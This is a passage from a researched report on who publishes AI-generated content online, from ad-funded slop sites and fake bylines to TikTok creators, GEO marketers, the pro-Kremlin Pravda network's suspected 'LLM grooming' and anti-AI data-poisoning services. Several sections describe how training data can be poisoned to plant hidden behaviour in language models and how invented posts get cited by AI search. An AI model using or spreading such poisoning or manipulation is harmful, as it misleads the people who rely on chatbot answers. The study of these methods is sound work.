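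He and Govindan also looked for sites with identical software and found 270 groups containing 1,094 of the mostly AI-written sites. Identical software is weaker evidence of shared ownership, because many unrelated people use the same popular programs. Only 36 of the groups also shared an advertising ID, affiliate tag, email address or distinctive footer.

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group that ran more than 200 sites built to collect advertising money. DoubleVerify's researchers found that the operators had left their prompts in the sites' code. The prompts followed templates, so one person's instructions could shape articles on hundreds of sites.

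Some owners put AI text on old web addresses. Of the 2,470 mostly AI-written sites that Bing returned for He and Govindan's searches, 1,669 already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. A third of these had previously been almost empty or inactive for at least three years, compared with about 6 percent of the other sites. HackySackGame.com was an unused address in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit. It later hosted articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

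The archive does not show who bought these addresses or why, but an old address is attractive because other sites may still link to it. Those links can help new articles rank higher in search results, and they make a site more likely to be included in Common Crawl.

Other old sites stayed active and switched to AI text. On 883 sites with enough archived pages to compare, the detector flagged 5.4 percent of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3 percent of later ones. One car-maintenance site began every later guide with stray formatting code, almost certainly left over from a chatbot's answer. Owners also seem to have used AI to publish more. Among mostly AI-written sites with a steady record before ChatGPT, the typical site had 2.3 times as many new pages in the archive afterwards, compared with 0.7 times as many for other sites.

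### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media, run by the Australian brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, bought working publications instead of empty web addresses. Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company for the technology news site Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. According to Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, the brothers began in the early 2020s with a small group of sites, including several they had founded, such as the blogs Hack Spirit and Ideapod.

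At first, people wrote the articles. According to AV Club's summary of the investigation, *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*, the brothers settled in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and paid freelance writers there and in countries such as the Philippines to produce large amounts of content. Former insiders told Dupré and Christian that the company fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it turned to generative AI.

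As it automated more of the work, it then bought more sites, including Space Daily, which had covered space for three decades; Silicon Canals, a site about European technology; and VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food. Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. The company admitted using AI to some extent, but Dupré and Christian concluded that AI had written much of the material entirely.

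Many of the bylines were invented. Space Daily published articles under the names of Dr. Katherine Chen, supposedly a former NASA engineer, and Dr. James Whitfield, supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that neither exists. The company admitted that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials. It said it had stopped in May and was correcting or removing the older articles.

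Justin Brown describes the purchases differently in *Expanding Our Network*, writing that the company looks for publications with "authentic editorial identities and loyal readerships" and invests in their quality. He says the team has more than 25 people, including designers and software developers. If the network published 5,000 articles a month and 25 people did nothing but edit, each would have had 200 articles a month to check.

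Brown Brothers Media also seems to have relied more on Google than on loyal readers. In a 2025 press release, the company reported over 50 million page views a month and credited its reach to Google Discover, which recommends articles to people who have not searched for them. Outsiders can't easily verify that total, but Tangermann cites an estimate of ten million a month for Space Daily alone. The company's sites often took the top places in Google News with long, emotional headlines and many slightly different versions of one story. Each extra version cost almost nothing to produce and gave the company another chance to rank first.

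For a long time the company seems to have faced few consequences for publishing false articles. Once Futurism began asking questions, it deleted large numbers of articles and several of the invented authors. The investigation appeared on 17 September 2026. On 30 September, Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. The Greek news site Madata.GR reported in *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026) that by early October the sites had vanished from Google News and no longer appeared even in Google searches for their exact names.

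Google had given Futurism only a general comment before publication, so the timing suggests that the publicity prompted the penalty. Such an owner has much more reason to fear exposure of the whole operation than an error in one article. The penalty also did not remove copies already saved elsewhere. Chen's deleted profile survives in the Internet Archive, and any articles that Common Crawl saved before they were deleted will remain in its earlier releases.

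### Newspapers

Newspapers have more to lose from a false article, and they use AI much less. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI text, about 9 percent in all. Pangram's makers co-wrote the study, but in an outside test the detector wrongly flagged only 0.08 percent of human text, far too little to explain the 9 percent figure.

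Most of this text appeared in smaller newspapers. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 9.3 percent of articles from newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, and in 1.7 percent of articles from larger ones. The gap narrows to 8.5 versus 5.0 percent when each newspaper counts equally. They found circulation figures for only about half of the newspapers, and most of those figures were from 2019.

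The rate of AI use also varied by owner. It was above 15 percent at two chains of local papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1 percent at Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*. Advance Publications used AI in 81 percent of its weather articles. The rate was 31 percent for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8 percent for articles in English, possibly because bilingual papers rely more on automated tools.

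A small newspaper can fill space with AI articles without paying a reporter to write them. But it publishes them under its own name, so an error can lead to lost subscribers, a public correction or a libel suit. These risks seem to influence editors, since the rate of AI use was 27.7 percent for weather but only 5.2 percent for crime and law and 4.3 percent for war. Caution doesn't fully explain these differences, because the rate for health articles was 11.7 percent, even though bad health advice can do serious harm.

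The danger is also smaller when readers don't know that AI wrote an article. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Hallucinations (made-up details) appeared in 41 percent of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, 8.2 times the rate for human-written articles. However, short-staffed papers may make more mistakes even without AI.

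At the largest newspapers, much of the AI text comes from outside the newsroom. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, 4.5 percent of opinion articles showed AI use, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guest writers, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. AI lets a guest writer reach the public with less work, but an error can embarrass both the writer and the newspaper.

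Established publishers are not always cautious with AI text. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one person now writes most of Quartz, a well-known business news site, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including any checking.

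## Who posts AI content on social platforms and marketplaces?

A social platform shows each post to people who may never have heard of the account, so a publisher doesn't need a website or links from other sites. Sometimes the platform pays for the views. Some people use this to earn money or build an audience. Others sell products, teach courses, defraud strangers or just enjoy making things, and one person may do several of these. Most of the evidence comes from investigators who looked for accounts that post AI content heavily, so it describes those accounts much better than it describes everyone who posts it.

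### Facebook Pages that post for reach

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses, groups or topics) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the Pages had a mean of 146,681 followers and a median of 81,000. The most common subjects were houses and cabins (43 Pages), children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). One picture of a kitchen received 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

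DiResta and Goldstein classed a Page as spam if it posted low-effort content very often and either lured people to an outside website or gained followers in a suspicious way. Many spam Pages put a link in the first comment under an image. The link often led to a site full of ads, and some of those sites seemed to be mainly AI text.

Scam Pages gave false information about who ran them, offered products that did not exist, or had been stolen or secretly sold. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. In December 2023 someone renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images, and it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. The band's booking agent said hackers had taken it. A third group of Pages posted many unlabelled AI images without any clear sign of manipulation, and their owners may simply have wanted an audience.

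Facebook's recommendations probably helped all three groups. Posts from accounts that users had no connection to rose from 8 percent of main feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24 percent in the third quarter of 2023. A Page could therefore reach millions of people who had never followed it.

The 125 Pages are not a representative sample. DiResta and Goldstein found them through repeated captions, tips from users and their own feeds, and recognised AI images partly by mistakes such as a third hand. They acknowledge that this method is more likely to find careless operators than those who removed flawed images. They did not interview any operators, so they had to infer their motives.

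Similar operations still exist. During the American war against Iran, content mills made thousands of patriotic videos of AI-generated soldiers for Facebook, according to *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Creators paid by the view

In 2024 Facebook paid some creators a "performance bonus" for popular posts. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi video in which an instructor shows viewers a Page full of AI-generated images of starving people and claims that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes. He also recommends a Page of houses shaped like animals, because its visitors are mostly American and advertisers pay more to reach them. This gives creators in India a reason to make images that attract Americans.

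TikTok pays creators through its Creator Rewards Program. As of August 2026, an account needed more than 100,000 views in the previous 30 days to qualify, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). It also needs 10,000 followers and a base in one of seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, according to *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), which cites journalists' figures of $0.50 to $1 in pay per thousand views. A website with three ads on each page might earn about $10 per thousand visits, so a TikTok creator needs 10 to 20 times the audience to earn as much, although TikTok finds that audience for the creator.

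Tang and Wikström (2024) spoke to some of these creators for *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'*. One, Xiaonan, took up AI content as a side job after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and told viewers of a live tutorial that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one month. Other creators combined AI content with driving for Uber or selling goods on the street. A stay-at-home mother said she found making AI content more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food.

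Some creators took popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added AI narration in languages such as French, Indonesian or Swedish, and posted them abroad. They often ran several accounts, sometimes dozens, for viewers in different countries. China is not among the seven countries where TikTok pays creators, so some of them presumably register accounts elsewhere or earn money in other ways.

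Tang, Wikström and two colleagues later published a longer study based on fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025. According to the summary in ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), some creators reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month, and a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. At 50 videos a week, even the highest reported income comes to about 32 Australian dollars per video.

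Platforms can also stop paying creators. YouTube allows AI videos but withholds payment from some of their makers (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). It has also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Human creators who never show their faces complain that the crackdown hurts them too. Like the owner of an ad-funded website, a channel owner risks losing all the channel's income at once, which is another reason to run several accounts.

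*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit forbid people to earn money from AI content, while DeviantArt, Patreon and SoundCloud allow it with restrictions. These rules remove or weaken one motive for posting but leave others, such as attracting customers to a business elsewhere.

### Many attempts and many copies

Payment by views rewards people who post a lot, just as advertising rewards websites with many pages. If each video independently has a 1 percent chance of going viral, someone who posts 50 videos has a 39 percent chance that at least one will, and someone who posts 200 has an 87 percent chance.

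Copying popular formats improves the odds further. If it raised the chance of a hit from 1 to 3 percent per video, 50 videos would give a 78 percent chance of at least one. The creators in the Chinese fieldwork studied videos that had already gone viral, tested variations, mass-produced the ones that worked and dropped the rest. In 2024, a TikTok search for "pet dance motorcycle" returned hundreds of videos of animals doing the same dance, all made with one AI template.

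These creators publish most of their attempts and use viewers' reactions to choose what to generate next, whereas the aquarium owner from the earlier example chose between drafts before publishing. Failures may stay online, but each success leads to many imitations, so popular formats end up with the most copies.

Researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics tracked 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, *Agentic AI Accounts*, 2025). Two-thirds of the accounts stuck to a single theme. Together, the 354 accounts had posted 43,798 videos and received more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 views per video.

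Accounts varied widely around that average. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, one account posted 187 videos, and only one of them passed 10,000 views. Another account received 98 million views in the same month. None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten with the most views, and the correlation between posts and views across the active accounts was 0.20. Stanusch and colleagues explain that a few viral videos can outweigh many ordinary ones. The weak correlation also suggests that posting more is a less reliable strategy than the people who teach it promise, at least for those who repeat a format that viewers don't want.

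Few of these videos earned money from TikTok directly. Only 129 accounts had enough followers for the rewards program, and only 13 percent of their posts met its other conditions. At the prices Stanusch and colleagues collected in 2025, a minute of video cost $4.80 with one of the cheapest models and $24 with Google's Veo 3. At TikTok's reported rates, the $4.80 video would need about 5,000 to 10,000 views to pay for itself, and the $24 video would need 24,000 to 48,000. Many creators use free tools or still images instead.

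### People who sell courses and supplements

People can make money teaching others to make AI content even when the method doesn't work for the students. Xiaonan and two partners sell classes, and he charges for his best prompts, headlines and hashtags. Software companies sell similar help. Stanusch and colleagues found websites that offer catalogues of supposedly viral topics, suggested prompts and a video generator. Hundreds of customers may then post variations on an idea that one person chose.

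Product marketers earn money when a viewer buys something. In July 2026, 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* examined Rosabella, a supplement brand that creators promoted for a commission. One creator, Harry Chang, explained his method on YouTube. He copied the script of another account's video, changed it slightly, and had AI-generated women deliver it with a synthetic voice. The video received 1.3 million views, and Chang said it had earned him $67,420. He advised creators who sell health products to 50-year-olds to use a character of that age.

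Rosabella's founder said in a promotional video that the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. A related company advertised for an editor who could produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. A competitor, Humann, has sued Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that Ambrosia coached creators in a private chat group and that hundreds of videos featured invented doctors and other false authorities. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not alleged facts showing that Ambrosia caused or materially contributed to the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

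Videos promoting a product can be about something unrelated to it. In January 2025, 404 Media found a TikTok account with dozens of slideshows about North Korea, all with AI-generated covers and all promoting an anti-ageing supplement. One had more than 3 million views. Sellers used similar tactics before they turned to AI. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, found them editing weight-loss products into strangers' videos in 2021 and using deepfake doctors in 2023.

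A creator whom TikTok pays earns money when people just watch a strange video, but a marketer needs them to believe something about a product. Marketers therefore have a stronger reason to copy persuasive scripts, including false ones.

### Specialists, hobbyists and occasional users

Specialised accounts seem to produce most of the AI content that TikTok users find through search. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by AI Forensics researchers, examined the top 30 results for hashtags such as #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and specialised accounts had posted over 80 percent of those. Instagram had far less AI imagery, and specialised accounts had posted only about 15 percent of it, though that figure is based on a handful of posts.

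Kapwing, a company that sells video software, gave a higher estimate. It judged 59 percent of the TikTok videos shown to new accounts to be AI slop, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). Kapwing looked at a feed rather than search results, and its count depends on what it considers slop. Both studies measured what TikTok showed people, which may differ a lot from what people upload.

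Some people post AI content mainly for pleasure. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who runs a channel of AI-generated kitten videos, said the work is creative and fun (MPR News, 2025). Others seem to want followers or standing, which DiResta and Goldstein call "clout". These motives are hard to separate from money because a hobbyist with a large following can start to earn from it. An Arizona creator whose AI video of a kangaroo at an airport went viral said he made $15,000 in commissions in three months, according to *The Washington Post*, quoted in FlowingData's *Business of making AI slop videos*.

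Hobbyists may be far more numerous than the studies suggest, because studies that count only accounts with at least 50 AI images, or accounts that post almost nothing else, leave out people who post an AI picture now and then. YouTube's chief executive said that more than a million channels used AI tools in a single month, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). Many of those channels may have used AI for only a small part of a video, so the figure is not a count of channels that publish AI-generated work.

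### AI content for sale

Marketplace buyers can reject AI content before they pay, whereas viewers who dislike a video have already watched some of it. CGTrader, which sells 3D models for games, films and 3D printing, began accepting AI-generated models around the summer of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). These models soon made up 17.6 percent of uploads but only 1.1 percent of revenue, as Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance* reports.

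These shares would mean that the average human-made model earned about 19 times as much as the average AI-generated one if every model had been new. The true gap is probably smaller, because CGTrader has sold human-made models since 2011 and the older ones still bring in money. But buyers also complained about quality. In a CGTrader survey, 20 percent said AI-generated models were not good enough, 7 percent used them only after heavy editing, and 5 percent said they worked well, according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*.

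Poor sales won't necessarily stop the uploads. If a 3D model costs a few cents to generate, a seller can list a thousand and profit from two or three sales. CGTrader's chief executive says the site ranks models by sales and buyers' ratings rather than by volume, which should make unsold ones harder to find. The figures do not show who the sellers are, or whether a few account for most AI uploads.

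Companies also publish AI entertainment on a large scale. An industry association quoted by Sixth Tone said that China's video industry released about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, and that 95 percent of them were AI-generated. That is more than 1,300 AI dramas a day. There is much less evidence about who sells AI books and music. DiResta and Goldstein point to reports of AI scam books on Amazon, and SoundCloud's payment rules suggest that it expects people to upload AI music for money, but neither source provides much information about the sellers.

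### Country, age, occupation and income

There appears to be no representative survey of the people who publish AI content. Surveys of AI users can't substitute for one, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or help with an email usually publishes nothing, while one person with a few automated accounts may post thousands of times a year.

Surveys of creators come closer to showing who posts AI content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) asked creators where they publish, whether they earn money from it and how often they use AI. But it recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. People who run stolen Facebook Pages are unlikely to sign up, and even less likely to answer honestly.

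What remains is a collection of cases and unrepresentative samples.

| Characteristic | What investigators found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines (Koebler) and in China (Tang and Wikström); one group of Facebook Pages with operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States (DiResta and Goldstein) | No one has measured each country's share |
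| Language | 51% of specialised TikTok accounts set to English, 21.6% to Italian (Stanusch and colleagues) | The researchers searched from Italy, and a setting need not match the owner's language |
| Age | A 20-year-old student in Florida (FlowingData); supplement marketers in their twenties (404 Media) | A few individuals |
| Occupation | Housewives, students and unemployed people (Tang and Wikström) | A course seller's description of his customers |
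| Income | AUD 2,700 to 7,000 a month for some creators in China (ADM+S Centre) | Creators reported it themselves |

The evidence about where creators live is probably the most useful, because several investigators independently found creators in Asia who make content for richer countries, though this doesn't show that most creators live in Asia. The income figures are the least reliable. Xiaonan, Chang and the Hindi instructor all teach others their methods, so they have a reason to make the work sound profitable. The figures also tend to miss people who gave up after a month, because they rarely make videos about it.

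Investigators also tend to find the accounts that are easiest to see. Stanusch and colleagues used a TikTok account to like AI videos, then collected the accounts that TikTok recommended to it. This was a sensible way to find specialists, but the feed quickly narrowed to whatever the researchers had just watched. They believe this partly explains why so many of the accounts they collected posted sexualised images of women. Journalists likewise choose cases strange or harmful enough to make a story. An unremarkable account that posts competent AI travel tips is unlikely to appear in either kind of investigation.

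### Large audiences and small amounts of text

Even the most popular of these accounts may contribute little to a language model's training data. Common Crawl under-represents them because its crawler can't log in. In 2025 TikTok showed visitors without an account only six results per search, so Stanusch and colleagues had to create accounts to see more. Some profiles opened without a login, so a crawler might reach part of the site.

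The amount of text also matters. The 43,798 videos that Stanusch and colleagues counted received billions of views, but if each had a 30-word caption, the captions would total about 1.3 million words. The 290,000 posts on the 18 linked websites that He and Govindan found would total about 145 million words at 500 words each, over a hundred times as much. Speech in the videos would add more text, but only if a developer collected and transcribed it.

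Social platforms can still affect the open web indirectly. The spam Pages on Facebook sent visitors to websites full of ads, and the ad income can pay for more AI articles that crawlers can reach. Marketplace listings are usually public, so a crawler can save the description of a 3D model even if nobody has bought it. Companies such as Meta and Google can also train models on posts from their own platforms without crawling them. But an account's view count indicates very little about how much text it contributes to a corpus built from Common Crawl.

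## Who publishes in order to influence AI systems themselves?

Most of the publishers described so far want to reach people, even if they depend on a search engine or a platform to do it. Others write mainly for AI systems. Some of these want chatbots to recommend a product or repeat a political claim, and a few want to make AI models worse.

A page can influence a chatbot through retrieval or through training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while answering, and text from some of the pages it finds becomes part of the model's input. This text can shape the answer but doesn't change the model, so the page's influence ends once it drops out of the search results. Training happens months earlier and does change the model, which can then repeat what it learned from the page without searching, even after the page is gone.

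Most of the evidence concerns retrieval because it is easier to study than training. A researcher can post a page today and check tomorrow whether a chatbot cites it, but has to wait for a new model to see whether training on the page had any effect.

### Marketers who want chatbots to recommend them

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems cite or repeat them. Traditional search engine optimisation uses keywords, links and site structure to raise a page's rank, while GEO is meant to make the page's content visible in a chatbot's answer (*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, 2026). *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats being cited and shaping the answer as separate stages. For example, a chatbot could list the aquarium owner's article as a source and still tell the reader to wait for the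 water to clear.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise pages rewritten to influence AI systems. They ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini's search tool had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9 percent. Among pages with a stated modification date, the flagged share rose from 7.0 percent of those modified in 2024 to 16.4 percent of those modified in 2026.

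Some of that rise may come from the spread of AI text. In tests on ordinary pages, the detector wrongly flagged AI-written text more often than human-written text, by about 11 percentage points, presumably because some AI writing resembles GEO. If the AI-written share of these pages grew by 25 points in two years, this difference would add about 3 points to the flagged share, roughly a third of the rise. The growth of GEO may also partly explain the rise that Flynn and Fischer reported in ad requests from AI slop pages.

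GEO advisers often tell publishers to add question-and-answer sections, summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested this advice on 158,099 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave to commercial questions over 90 days. In the main dataset, pages with a question-and-answer section received 18 percent more citations than pages without one. This advantage disappeared among pages on the same website, because websites that chatbots already cite often are more likely to have such sections. The other three practices showed no significant benefit within a website either.

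Pages received more citations when their title or one of their paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. But a page's content explained little of the difference in citations between pages on the same site, while the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained much more. ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three, mostly from the top of its list. In a follow-up test, all 22,315 addresses it cited were among its search results.

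By contrast, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, no cited page supported the mention in 46 percent of cases, so the model had probably often learned the name in training. In another experiment, Chen and Koudas gave product descriptions with randomly assigned brand names to ChatGPT's model and told it that the names carried no information. One description still reached the top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another.

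A marketer might therefore want to change what future models learn about a brand. Chen and Koudas suggest this but do not test it. Models have probably learned a lot about large brands from years of news coverage, reviews and advertising, which a few hundred new articles may not outweigh. The experiments also used small models, and larger ones may rely more or less heavily on brand names.

Posts can influence AI answers faster through retrieval. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that did not exist on the web and published posts about it. Within a week, eight of the ten AI search platforms they monitored had cited the posts. They also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and one platform cited the vendor's text within an hour. The vendor result comes from a single purchase, and both tests were unusually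 easy because no other pages explained the invented topics. The researchers do not claim that such posts can reliably change answers about established subjects.

Chatbots also cite AI-generated text, whether or not its publisher meant to influence them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, the Pangram detector classified about 16 percent as AI-generated.

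| Chatbot | Share of cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos regard the overall figure as a lower bound. Pangram missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23 percent. ChatGPT's share also seems too low, because the researchers calculated it from all the sources ChatGPT cited, including those whose text they could not extract. Excluding those sources would raise it to about 10 percent if extraction failed as often for ChatGPT as for the others.

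The audit does not show that the publishers were trying to influence chatbots. Almost all the AI-generated sources came from outside the 25 most-cited domains, and many may belong to businesses that just wanted to appear in Google search results.

### Propaganda networks

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, works with Pangram Labs to count AI content farms. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports a total of 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier. NewsGuard tied 358 of them, about 12 percent, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that runs websites imitating local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The total is far below advertising firms' counts of AI slop domains, partly because human analysts check each site and include it only if it looks like the work of human journalists and does not disclose its use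 of AI.

A fake local newspaper seems designed mainly for human readers. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, known as LLM grooming, from Storm-1516's stories, which spread so widely that they eventually turn up in search results. Storm-1516 may therefore affect chatbots without targeting them.

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to NewsGuard findings reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network translates and reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original content. Its operators therefore influence the web mainly by choosing what to copy. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed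 to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

The evidence of intent is indirect. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

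### Does the Pravda network change chatbots' answers?

Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that these repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) submitted 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Another 30 or so answers linked to a Pravda site without supporting the claim, often with a warning that the claim was unverified.

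The choice of questions does not fully explain the gap, because five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's own report. Even if all 21 false answers had been among the 160 answers to those five prompts, the rate would have been only 13 percent. Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard failed to distinguish chatbots repeating false claims from chatbots flagging them as disinformation. The two studies also tested different sets of chatbots.

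Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to very specific prompts about stories that mainstream media had not reported. When only a propaganda site has written about a story, a chatbot that searches for it has little else to cite. A propagandist could target these gaps, but the Pravda network copies stories whether or not others cover them.

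Later audits fit this explanation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), which used an automated system to ask questions on a larger scale, concludes that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When answers presented the Kremlin's view, they cast doubt on it more than half the time.

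Both results can be right. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70 percent of answers on obscure topics and 2 percent of answers on other topics. If one question in fifty concerns an obscure topic, the overall rate is only about 3 percent. An audit's result therefore depends heavily on which questions the auditors choose, and they do not know how often real users ask about obscure topics.

Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them.

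Language may make an even larger difference. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. These percentages are not rates of false answers, because an assistant can cite a source without endorsing it.

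### What is known about propaganda in training data?

None of these audits isolates the effect of training. Counting links cannot establish whether LLM grooming has worked this way, because a link shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, whereas a model could repeat a false claim it learned in training without linking to any page.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, provides the most direct evidence. It found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, the Russian state broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, the researchers could prompt a major open-weights model, which anyone can download, to reproduce this material almost word for word.

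This is good evidence that the model trained on the text, though perhaps not on the Pravda network's copy, since the network reposts articles from elsewhere. It does not show that the model repeats the claims in answer to ordinary questions, because a model can reproduce a text, such as a famous speech, without presenting its claims as true.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Changing a model's general account of the war in Ukraine is probably harder, because many other documents describe the same events.

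Further training may be able to repair a model that harmful text has shaped. Anthropic used it to remove most of the odd references to Jones Foods, although DFRLab describes a full retrain as the only remedy. Developers can also exclude sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, but such a list works only for sites that someone has already identified.

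### People who publish nonsense to spoil AI training

Some opponents of AI deliberately publish wrong or meaningless text so that models will learn from it. Others mainly want to waste the time of the companies that copy their websites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of tools these people use. Data-poisoning services give crawlers readable text or code that contains errors, while crawler traps give them a seemingly endless series of generated pages.

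The people involved include website owners, artists and software developers, but few seem to publish poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action or tool against AI. Only 151 of these were about data poisoning, and 64 were about crawler traps. Posts about altering images to protect them from AI training were far more common.

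A few developers are responsible for much of the effort to influence AI systems. The creator of Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, wrote more than half of the posts in the Reddit community devoted to it. Website owners can pass crawlers' requests on to the service, so one developer's choices can determine what many sites send to crawlers. The study covers only Reddit, so it may miss groups that organise elsewhere.

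Some of the output has reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such text. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a crawler trap called Nepenthes, 55 from a trap that a blogger had built and 14 from Poison Fountain. It also saved 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another trap, which no Reddit post in the study had mentioned. If each of the six monthly crawls contained about two billion pages, all these documents would make up roughly one page in 2.4 million.

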